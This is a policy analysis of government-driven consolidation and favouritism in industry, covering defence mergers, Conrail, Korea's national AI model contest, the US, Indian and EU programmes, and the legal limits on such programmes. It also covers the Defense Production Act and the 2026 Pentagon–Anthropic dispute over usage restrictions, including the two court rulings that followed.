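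It is unclear how much of the industry's consolidation the dinner caused. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes the common belief that the industry would not have consolidated without it, and argues that this account attributes the change to a few decisions and leaves out other trends that mattered as much. The share of contract money going to the five largest contractors was flat for nine years and started to climb in 1994, which is consistent with an effect from the dinner but also with one from several years of falling budgets. The main effect of the Pentagon's encouragement was probably to show companies that the Pentagon would not oppose their mergers.

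### What the defence mergers did to procurement

Carril and Duggan (2020) provide the best measurement of the effects in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*. They used Pentagon records of unclassified contracts worth at least $25,000 from 1985 to 2001, about 4.3 million contract actions. They sorted these into 97 product markets, such as guided missiles or research, and calculated each market's HHI for each year. The five largest contractors' share of contract spending rose from 21.7 per cent in 1990 to 31.3 per cent in 2000.

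Carril and Duggan used firms' market shares from before each merger to predict how much the merger would raise the HHI in each market. Comparing more and less concentrated markets would not show the effect of mergers, because a firm might merge when it expects the Pentagon to award more contracts without competition. The merger would then seem to cause a change that the firm had already expected.

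The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta shows how this works. In guided missiles the two firms had 21.62 and 4.86 per cent of the contract money, for a predicted rise of 2 × 21.62 × 4.86 ≈ 210 points. In research and development they had 10.56 and 8.95 per cent, for a predicted rise of 189 points. In weapons such as guns, Martin Marietta had 20.68 per cent and Lockheed only 0.02, so the predicted rise was less than one point. If mergers change how the Pentagon buys, buying should change more in missiles and research than in guns. The calculation also allows for fixed differences between markets and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

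Carril and Duggan give the example of a merger between two firms that each hold 10 per cent of a market, which adds 200 points to the HHI. They estimate that such a merger would raise the share of money that the Pentagon awards without competition, or after receiving only one bid, by about 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 12 points, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

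The same merger would shift about 5 percentage points of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts. Under a fixed-price contract the contractor pays for overruns, while under a cost-plus contract the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. Cost-plus contracts made up 15 per cent of spending on average, so their share would rise by about a third. This estimate is less robust than the one for competition. When goods, services and research are allowed to follow separate trends, the effect shrinks by about a quarter and is no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

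As a check, Carril and Duggan looked at the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the Justice Department stopped in 1998. It should have had no effect, and the share of uncompetitive awards did not rise in the markets where the two firms overlapped most. But in the markets most affected by the Northrop–Grumman merger, concentration rose about nine times as much as the firms' shares predicted, while the Boeing merger had no detectable effect on concentration. Something besides the mergers probably affected the Northrop–Grumman markets, and the study may attribute some of that effect to the mergers.

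Carril and Duggan found no sign that prices rose. They couldn't calculate unit prices because the contract records show the money spent but not the quantities bought. They found that spending fell in the more affected markets relative to the others, and that the Pentagon modified and terminated fewer contracts there.

NBER's *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018) also covers the Pentagon's reports to Congress on its largest weapons programmes, which do record costs. The threshold for these reports is an expected $480 million in research or $2.79 billion in purchases. Programmes run by merging contractors became slightly more expensive than others, and their costs grew slightly more slowly, but both differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

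Carril and Duggan attribute this to the government's buying power. In many of these markets the Pentagon is the only customer, and a contractor that overcharges on one programme risks losing the next. This explanation is plausible but not directly tested. The data end in 2001, about four years after the last merger, so they can't show what happened once the remaining firms had grown used to few rivals. The study also doesn't measure weapon quality, delays, or the designs that firms no longer had a reason to develop.

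### A special statute: Conrail

According to Conrail's company history, six large railways in the north-eastern United States went bankrupt between 1967 and 1972 because of competition from trucks and aircraft and the collapse of coal traffic. A bankruptcy court normally reorganises one company at a time, which could not fix a network in which several failing railways ran parallel lines.

Congress therefore passed the Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973. The act created a planning body, the United States Railway Association, and a government-funded company, the Consolidated Rail Corporation, or Conrail. The planners decided which lines Conrail would receive, which would go to solvent railways and which nobody would take over. The association's *Final System Plan* also covers Conrail's finances, the value of the property and the number of workers needed. After Congress approved the plan,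 a second statute, enacted in February 1976, put it into effect, and Conrail started running trains that April.

The act overrode the choices of the old owners and creditors, but the government still had to pay them. Creditors challenged the act, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974 because the creditors could sue for compensation if the price was too low. Penn Central, the railway with the largest claim, settled for about $2.1 billion. The planners also wanted to preserve some competition by selling lines to solvent railways, but two of the intended buyers could not agree terms with the unions, so Conrail ended up with more of the network than planned.

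Conrail lost money for years and used roughly $7 billion of public funds. It made its first profit in 1981, and in 1987 the government sold its shares to the public for about $1.6 billion. The merger only partly explains the recovery. In 1980 Congress loosened price controls on all railways, and in 1981 it let Conrail give up commuter trains and abandon unprofitable lines faster. Conrail lasted in its original form until 1999, when two larger railways, CSX and Norfolk Southern, divided most of it between them.

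### AI and chip mergers with state backing

As of late 2026, no government is known to have forced a merger of AI developers or AI chipmakers. The three mergers below had some state involvement, but the companies made each agreement themselves.

Rebellions and Sapeon, two South Korean designers of AI chips, agreed to merge in 2024 and completed the merger that December. Sapeon belonged to the SK group, the conglomerate that had bought Hynix. No order or loan freeze like those of 1998 is known, and the largest public investment came after the merger. In March 2026 Rebellions raised 640 billion won ($419 million), of which 300 billion came from the state-backed National Growth Fund and the state-owned Korea Development Bank, according to The Korea Herald's *Rebellions secures W640b pre-IPO funding*.

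The money is part of a programme officials call "K-Nvidia". Rebellions concentrates on running models cheaply rather than competing with Nvidia for training, as Gordon (2026) describes in *Backed by Samsung, SK Hynix, and the Korean government*. The merger removed one independent firm, but IBTimes Singapore's *South Korea Bets $166 Million on AI Chip Startup Rebellions* still lists FuriosaAI, DeepX and Mobilint beside Rebellions as the country's major AI chip start-ups.

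The Chinese chipmaker Hygon announced in May 2025 that it would absorb Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers. Shine's *Hygon to acquire Sugon in US$16.2b share swap* reports that Sugon had incubated Hygon and still owned 27.96 per cent of it. The state made the deal easier by revising its restructuring rules. TrendForce cites a report that the merger would be the first of its type between listed companies since the revision.

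Hygon dropped its planned merger with Sugon on 10 December 2025. KrASIA's *Hygon scraps merger plan with Sugon* (2025) attributes the decision to changed market conditions and the size of the transaction. TrendForce's *China A-Share Firms Reportedly Scrap 20+ M&A Deals in Nov–Dec* (2025) shows that it was part of a wider wave of cancelled mergers among listed Chinese companies, several of them chipmakers. State influence did not save the merger, even though a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences controls Sugon. Hygon has kept growing on its own. Li's *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand, but growth slows* (2026) reports that its revenue rose 58 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, although its shares had fallen steeply.

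The third merger is between two AI developers: Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses and governments, and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha. They announced their plan in April 2026 with the support of the Canadian and German governments, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*, and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reported that the combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Although both companies call it a merger, it looks much more like a takeover by Cohere.

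By mid-November the deal was "in the final stages of completion", according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026), and there was no report that it had closed.

The Canadian government invested money as well as expressing support. In October, Cohere (2026) announced the first part of a funding round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars and named the government among the new investors, without saying how much it had invested. The lead investor is the Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl. It had already promised the merged company €500 million and will supply computing capacity through its own cloud business. Private money was therefore at least as important to the deal as government support.

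The merger will remove one independent firm but no frontier developer. Marchandon reports in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* that Aleph Alpha had already stopped developing frontier models. Cohere had annual recurring revenue of $240 million last year, while Aleph Alpha's latest public accounts, for 2023, show revenue below €1 million. Without the merger, Aleph Alpha might well have shrunk further or looked for another buyer, so the governments were probably supporting a consolidation that was already under way in the market.

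### Staff, chips and contracts

The rare-earth groups and Conrail owned mines and railway lines, which could not move, so a new owner controlled them from the first day even if the previous managers objected. LG Semicon is closer to an AI company because Hyundai needed its engineers as well as its factories, and a strike threat and resignations hurt the merger. Staff matter even more at a frontier developer, and researchers who object to the new owner can leave. The buyer would get the weights of existing models but might lose the people who know how to build the next one.

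The merged firm would not automatically have more compute either. According to Epoch AI's figures for December 2025, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI together used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Google DeepMind. To use all that compute for one very large project, they would need software that ran well on both sets of machines and fast enough connections between their data centres. Chips from different makers need different software, which is one reason China's planners struggled to combine their Nvidia and Huawei sites. A merger with OpenAI or Anthropic would bring mostly contracts to rent compute, which the providers might have the right to renegotiate or end.

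Compute providers resemble the older cases more closely. They own buildings, power connections and machines, and a statute could assign these site by site, much as planners assigned railway lines to Conrail. But chips lose value much faster than tracks do. Conrail ran its first train two years after the first Conrail act, and AI chips would be well on their way to obsolescence after a similar delay.

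The US government also lacks most of the leverage that governments used to push the earlier mergers. It controls none of the five frontier developers, and they don't depend on state-controlled banks as LG Semicon did. A US president would therefore struggle to copy Korea's method, though a government that lends heavily to data-centre builders might gain some of the same influence over compute providers. Any country could still pass a special statute. Congress passed the Conrail acts when the railways were bankrupt and few people wanted to own them, but the owners of a profitable or fast-growing AI company would demand far more compensation and fight the law much harder.

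The government could most easily repeat its role as customer, because the Pentagon already buys AI. If two of its suppliers merged, Carril and Duggan's results suggest that it would award more contracts without real competition. Their reassuring result on prices is less likely to apply. The Pentagon could restrain the defence contractors because they had almost nobody else to sell to, whereas a frontier developer sells to millions of businesses and individuals. A merged developer could raise prices for all of them without losing its main customer.

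## Choosing preferred firms

A government that can't force firms to merge can still help some of them and not others. The other firms don't lose any licences and may go on doing everything they did before, but they have to compete with rivals that have free chips, cheap loans or an official recommendation.

### How a designation shifts an industry

To designate preferred firms, officials publish criteria, firms apply, and judges pick a few. Being chosen helps the winners beyond the benefits that come with the designation, because investors and customers may see it as a sign of quality. They may also see a failed application as a sign of low quality.

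The later effect of favoring one firm depends on how strongly the market rewards size. Suppose two developers, X and Y, each own 100 units of compute, and the government gives X a one-time grant of 50 more. Customers and investors then pay for 100 new units across the industry every year. The table shows X's share of all compute under three ways of dividing those new units.

| How the firms divide the new units | Just after the gift | One year later | Three years later |
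|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 60% | 57% | 55% |
| In proportion to each firm's compute | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| In proportion to the square of each firm's compute | 60% | 63% | 67% |

If both firms get the same amount of new compute, the effect of the gift fades, and the government has to keep paying to keep X ahead. If a better model wins more than its share of customers, as the example assumes by using squares, one gift is enough for X's lead to keep growing. Y still grows, from 100 units to about 179 in three years, but its investors may give up on it long before its customers do. The example leaves out skill, which made up for a good deal of missing compute in South Korea.

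### Korea's contest for a national model

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a project to develop AI models that Korean organisations could train, change and run without depending on a foreign lab. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe it as a tournament. The Ministry of Science and ICT supports several teams, tests them roughly every six months, drops the weakest and gives that team's resources to the others.

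Fifteen consortia applied and ten passed a document review. In August 2025 the ministry picked the five led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to cut the field to four teams, then three, then two at the end of 2026. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* put the combined support at 200 billion won, about $140 million at the time, and reported that the ministry also planned to give the chosen firms an official "K-AI" label.

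Compute was the main benefit. According to Kan and colleagues, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud and lent them to the other three teams. It also planned to buy about 10 billion won of datasets and 20 billion won of broadcast video for the teams to share. Each team could also get about $2 million to buy its own data and about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, an offer only Upstage took up.

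The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points and a panel of ten outside experts for 35. The other 25 came from 49 experienced AI users who tried services built on the models. LG came first with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reported. NC AI came last and was eliminated.

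The ministry then removed Naver Cloud as well, although its score was high enough to advance. Naver's model used encoders, which turn images and sound into numbers the main model can process, from the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry accepted open-source designs but required each team to start from fresh weights and train them itself. Kan and colleagues say the ministry settled this rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply.

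That left three teams, one fewer than planned. The ministry reopened the fourth place to everyone who had lost so far. It chose Motif Technologies, which Digital Today lists among the applicants that had missed out in 2025. Motif had fewer than 30 staff and had raised $17 million.

### How Motif came first and last

Before the second round, Motif's new model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several published tests into one number. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. It published its full scores only after Motif filed an objection. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the breakdown.

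| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

User scores appear to have decided the outcome between LG and Motif, although vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that no single category had decided the result. Motif was 4 points ahead of LG on benchmarks and 2.4 behind in the expert scores, so with equal user scores Motif would have advanced and LG would have been eliminated.

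Motif also objected to how the ministry converted index scores into 25 of the 40 benchmark points. The published scores fit a proportional conversion in which an index score of 100 would earn all 25 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became a lead of 4 benchmark points. But the best model in the world scored only 63 at the time, so much of the scale went unused. Motif would still have finished about a point behind LG if a score of 63 had earned all 25 points, but about a point ahead if the contestants' highest score had earned them.

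Kan and colleagues call the result baffling. They write that the user tests were not blind, which may have favoured famous names, and that the experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact" on which a conglomerate has an obvious advantage. The ministry defended the result by saying that the project also had service goals and that it had agreed the criteria with the teams beforehand. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026), it also argued that a separate Korean benchmark gave a fuller picture because it covered the Korean language, safety and reliability. The ministry had asked the index's operator whether any team had trained its model specifically for the test, and the operator found no evidence of that.

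The ministry had good reason to consider usability, since a national model that people find awkward to use is a poor result. Letting testers see the brands is much harder to defend, because a blind test would have been easy to run.

### The ministry's doubts

Ministry officials began questioning the project's design on the day they announced the second result, saying they were considering whether to give all the GPUs to one company instead of dividing them among several. Motif had scored 47, while the leading American models listed in Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) scored 61 to 63. The project's goal of 95 per cent of the performance of the best recent models would have required a score of about 58 to 60.

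The amounts were small by international standards. Each of the three remaining teams was to get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, worth around 40 billion won in rent. That equals about 2,300 H100s by the performance measure US export officials use, or less than half a per cent of the compute that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American frontier developers, was using at the end of 2025. On 27 August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether an evaluation method drawn up a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months.

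In October the ministry kept the contest and added a much larger project beside it. Ryu told reporters that firms and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. The draft budget for 2027 sets aside 4.7 trillion won, roughly $3 billion, which the state would invest in return for shares, alongside private money. 조 (2026), in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*, reports that 3.9 trillion of it would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Ryu said that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, but that Korea could aim for a level close to China's best models.

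In mid-February 2027 the ministry will choose two of the three remaining teams. It plans to give them priority in the new project, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. It has not decided who will run the project. One idea is a joint company in which several developers build a single model, which would be close to a government-directed merger of their model-building work. Some in the industry worry that such a company would revolve around conglomerates with capital and data centres and leave little room for start-ups.

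The changes of plan have also been hard on the contestants. Officials first said that support for the final two might change, then that it would continue as planned. In 세계일보's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다*, a participating start-up said that firms carry all of the risk when policy shifts like this.

### The GPU operators and the losing firms

The ministry chose the operators of its GPUs separately from the model builders. For a 1.46 trillion won purchase of about 13,000 chips in 2025, it ran a month-long process of public bidding, proposal assessments and site inspections. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) reports that NHN Cloud received 7,656 chips, Naver Cloud 3,056 and Kakao 2,424. The government controls about 10,500 of them and allocates them to universities, research institutes and companies, while the operators keep the remaining fifth for their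 own use.

This put most of the new public compute with NHN Cloud, which wasn't one of the five model builders. It also kept Kakao, which had failed in the model contest, and Naver, which later left it, in the state's plans. Two of the original five teams in the contest also supplied rented chips to the other three, so SK Telecom, one of the two, could earn rent on the chips its rivals trained on.

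*논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까* (조 and 민, 2026) describes the stigma of elimination, which affected even technically strong companies, and falls in share prices. But none of the eliminated teams is known to have closed. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Motif have continued to apply what they built in fields such as defence, shipbuilding and robotics. Kakao and KT, both rejected in 2025, now lead two of the three consortia behind "AI for Everyone", a public AI service due on 15 December 2026. SK Telecom leads the third.

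Kan and colleagues feared that Motif might have to leave Korea to find money and compute. On 9 November Nvidia announced that it planned to invest an undisclosed sum in the company. Motif's chief executive told 서 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프…"내년 1분기부터 수익 창출* that Nvidia had made contact after seeing a preview of the model in July, before Motif was eliminated. Motif plans to release its next model in early 2027 and hasn't decided whether to join the government's frontier project. The contest had given Motif the use of 768 chips, and the model it trained attracted Nvidia, which still planned to invest after the judges eliminated the company.

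So far the contest has cut the number of teams with state-funded compute from five to three, but it hasn't reduced the number of Korean developers or closed their gap with the leaders. IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* reports that on a newer, harder version of the index, the main Korean models scored between 8 and 14 on 2 December, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 66. The list did not include Motif.

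### America's long list of champions

The United States has used designation very differently, to promote exports. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, relayed a mid-November Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen national champions to help them compete with Chinese rivals abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department published its choices under the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.

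The department's list contains 33 consortia, drawn from 78 applications filed between April and June. Each offers foreign buyers a package. Some companies lead more than one consortium, so there are only 19 lead companies, which the programme calls anchor members. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among them. Each standing package must include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for particular industries.

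The department lists the package in a catalogue that American officials show to foreign governments and companies, but the label does not come with a contract or a grant. The department's International Trade Administration said in July that support may include government advocacy, access to federal financing and faster reviews of export licences. A client note from the law firm Pillsbury describes the financing more modestly, as referrals to agencies such as the Export-Import Bank, which then apply their own rules.

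A list this wide probably does little to concentrate the American industry. A consortium can have any number of members, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), and a firm may belong to several. On 30 November the department also opened a second route for groups formed around a particular deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the deal requires, so a small security company could qualify without partnering with a chipmaker.

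Faster licence reviews could matter more than the other benefits, because a company that needs a licence under November's chip rule can start building earlier if its application goes to the front of the queue. How much earlier depends on the length of the queue, which the department doesn't publish. Any concentrating effect is likely to fall mainly on foreign firms. Packages can't include Chinese companies or technology, and Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department invites proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) warns that firms will have to check their partners for Chinese connections, which may lead some to drop Chinese suppliers altogether.

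### Selection in India and the EU

In April 2025, India's government chose its first model builder, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI, and gave it the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. By that September it had chosen twelve builders from more than 500 proposals. Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. Both are far smaller than the largest Korean models, and neither put India near the frontier.

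India asked data-centre companies to bid hourly prices for supplying compute, and let any qualified bidder join if it matched the lowest price for a given chip. More than a dozen companies now supply about 38,000 GPUs, which users rent at a subsidised rate. Supply was still uneven in the first round, when one company, Yotta, offered nearly half of the chips.

The European Union plans to support at most five "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In 2025 it received 76 expressions of interest. Most of the applicants will therefore get nothing, and because the sites are so large, other European providers will probably struggle to catch up with the winners.

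### What the law allows

Procurement law restricts favouritism when the government buys something. American agencies must normally hold an open competition, and a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office. These rules don't apply when the government only gives a firm an official label, and the Pentagon can avoid most of them by signing an "other transaction", a flexible agreement for prototypes. It used one in 2025 for its AI deal with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million. The United States, the EU and South Korea have signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which bars members from favouring domestic suppliers over those of other members in the purchases it covers, but a government can claim an exception for national security.

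The European Union has the strictest limits. Under Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state may not use public resources to give chosen firms an advantage that distorts competition and affects trade between members, unless an exception applies. A state must usually notify the European Commission of such aid and wait for approval. If it pays without approval, the Commission can make the firm return the money with interest.

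If France ran Korea's contest, lending GPUs to five companies for free would almost certainly count as state aid. France could use the standing exemption for research, but for a large company this covers only half the cost of industrial research and a quarter of the cost of development work, before bonuses. Several states can also jointly fund a project of common European interest. In December 2023, for example, the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion from seven countries for cloud projects at 19 companies. Such approvals take time, and the Commission expects the firms to share some of their results.

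World trade law is weaker. The WTO's subsidy agreement bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods in place of imports. Other subsidies to selected firms can be challenged only if they harm another member. The agreement covers goods, and access to an AI model is a service. This helps Korea, whose rules for "AI for Everyone" would be easy to challenge if they applied to goods such as car parts. They require at least half of each consortium's model use to come from its own Korean models and at least another 30 per cent from those of other Korean firms.

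The American programme is more exposed to a WTO challenge, because its financing depends on exports and AI chips are goods. But the WTO's subsidy agreement allows export credits that follow internationally agreed interest rates, and diplomatic help and faster licences don't count as financial contributions. Enforcement is also slow at best. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can usually appeal and leave the case undecided.

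### Contests, exit rules and picking winners

The main argument for a contest is that officials don't have to know the winner in advance. They can support several firms and then drop the weak ones. Dropping a firm is difficult once a government has tied its prestige to it as the single champion. Korea did something similar in the 1960s and 1970s, when it linked cheap credit to export sales. In effect, a firm's support depended on whether foreign customers bought its products, not on its development plan.

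In 2017 the economist Sabrina Howell compared small firms that narrowly won research grants from the US Department of Energy with firms that narrowly lost. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, but later grants of about $1 million had no such effect. Her results favour spreading small sums over many firms at an early stage. Korea did roughly this for Motif, but its plan for 4.7 trillion won does the opposite. The comparison is loose, because $150,000 wouldn't pay for a day of training a frontier model.

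The record of governments that chose the winners themselves is worse. Richard Beason and David Weinstein found in 1996 that Japan had directed a disproportionate share of its support between 1955 and 1990 to slow-growing industries, and found no sign that the support raised productivity. A 2015 study of Chinese manufacturers by Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that subsidies raised productivity more when the state spread them in ways that preserved competition. Neither study covers an industry in which one product costs billions to develop. The Korean ministry may well be right that it had spread its chips too thinly for a frontier model, even if spreading support works better in most industries.

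Korea's judges rejected Motif in 2025, let it in after disqualifying Naver, and removed it when it had the highest benchmark score in the field. Each decision may have been right by their own criteria, but such frequent reversals are poor evidence that officials can tell which developer deserves the whole budget. Opaque scoring also leaves room for political favouritism.

An exit rule works only if firms believe the government will keep to it, and Korea has changed the number of teams, the entry rules and the prize within 18 months. The ministry could also end support for weak teams without shrinking the field, by replacing each one with a newcomer. That would delay the final choice and keep the chips spread across more teams, which the ministry now wants to avoid. But it discovered what Motif could do only because a disqualification happened to free a place.

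## Compulsory orders, state shareholdings and nationalisation

A developer that loses a government contest keeps its models and customers and can decline later government offers. It has much less room to refuse when the government can issue binding orders, veto its decisions or take it over. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a binding order, and the dispute led two American courts to rule on how far the government may go in pressuring a frontier developer.

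### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the president could steer industry towards military needs without owning it. Under Title I, an agency can attach a priority rating to a contract. The supplier must put that contract ahead of its unrated work and pass the rating on to its own suppliers, who must do the same. A company that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A company that complies is not liable for damages to customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

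Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them at all. Before using this power to control the civilian market for a material, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting normal supply. Agencies rate hundreds of thousands of contracts a year but rarely allocate anything. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep masks and gloves in the country.

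Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act could concentrate compute without changing who owns it. Suppose a cloud company rents 50,000 chips to each of two developers, and the Pentagon places a rated order for another 40,000 so that the first developer can build a military model. If the cloud company has no spare chips, it would probably cut the second developer to 10,000, and that developer couldn't recover its losses. No president is known to have used the act this way.

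Under Title III, the government can lend, guarantee loans, buy products or promise to buy them when domestic industry would otherwise not supply something the military needs. It can also acquire shares. In July 2025 the Pentagon used Title III to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner. Together with a warrant for more shares, this could give it a stake of about 15 per cent.

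The US government has already applied the Defense Production Act to AI developers once. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the act's section on collecting information from industry to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Titles I and III of the US Defense Production Act expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025, and the next extension ran only to 30 September 2026. A priority order issued after that date is valid only if Congress has extended the powers again. Section 708, which covers voluntary agreements between competitors, is permanent.

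The act is much less clear on whether the government could make a developer change its model. The president can require "any person he finds capable" of performing a contract to accept it, but the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a retrained model without its usual refusals is a new product, and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. The government could reply that the statute is broader than the rules, which the department could rewrite. An order for an existing model on new contract terms would be easier to defend than an order to retrain it. In either case, Title I excludes contracts of employment, so officials couldn't compel individual researchers to do the work.

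An order to merge would have even less support, because Title I covers contracts, materials, services and facilities and does not authorize transferring ownership of a company. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users worked with Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security, under a usage policy that permitted offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the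 Pentagon used the model, and it had no technical means to enforce the policy or alter a model after delivery.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal decisions and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor the military depends on creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

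On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the DPA to compel it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic rather than use the DPA. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban could have stopped Anthropic from training or running its models, because Amazon and Google, which rent it much of its compute, also sell cloud services to the military. Hegseth followed the ban on 3 March with formal designations under two procurement laws.

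### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The procurement law in her case, section 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the law didn't let him forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

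Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Her strongest evidence was the government's own conduct. Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security under the DPA. On 4 March, after the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract. The Pentagon's four-page memo justifying the designation relied partly on a back door that Anthropic didn't have. Lin nonetheless held that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

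The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might do this to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised.

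The majority accepted that the Pentagon could break with Anthropic entirely instead of checking each system that used Claude, and that a hearing could wait until afterwards. It saw no retaliation, because the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic during its years of safety advocacy and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. The different statutes explain why one designation survived and the other didn't, but they don't explain why the two courts disagreed on the facts. Lin saw punishment for speech, while Katsas saw a contract dispute.

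Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do, and warned that the majority's reading would reach any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike. National Law Review suggests that under that reading, for example, an online software provider could become a supply-chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

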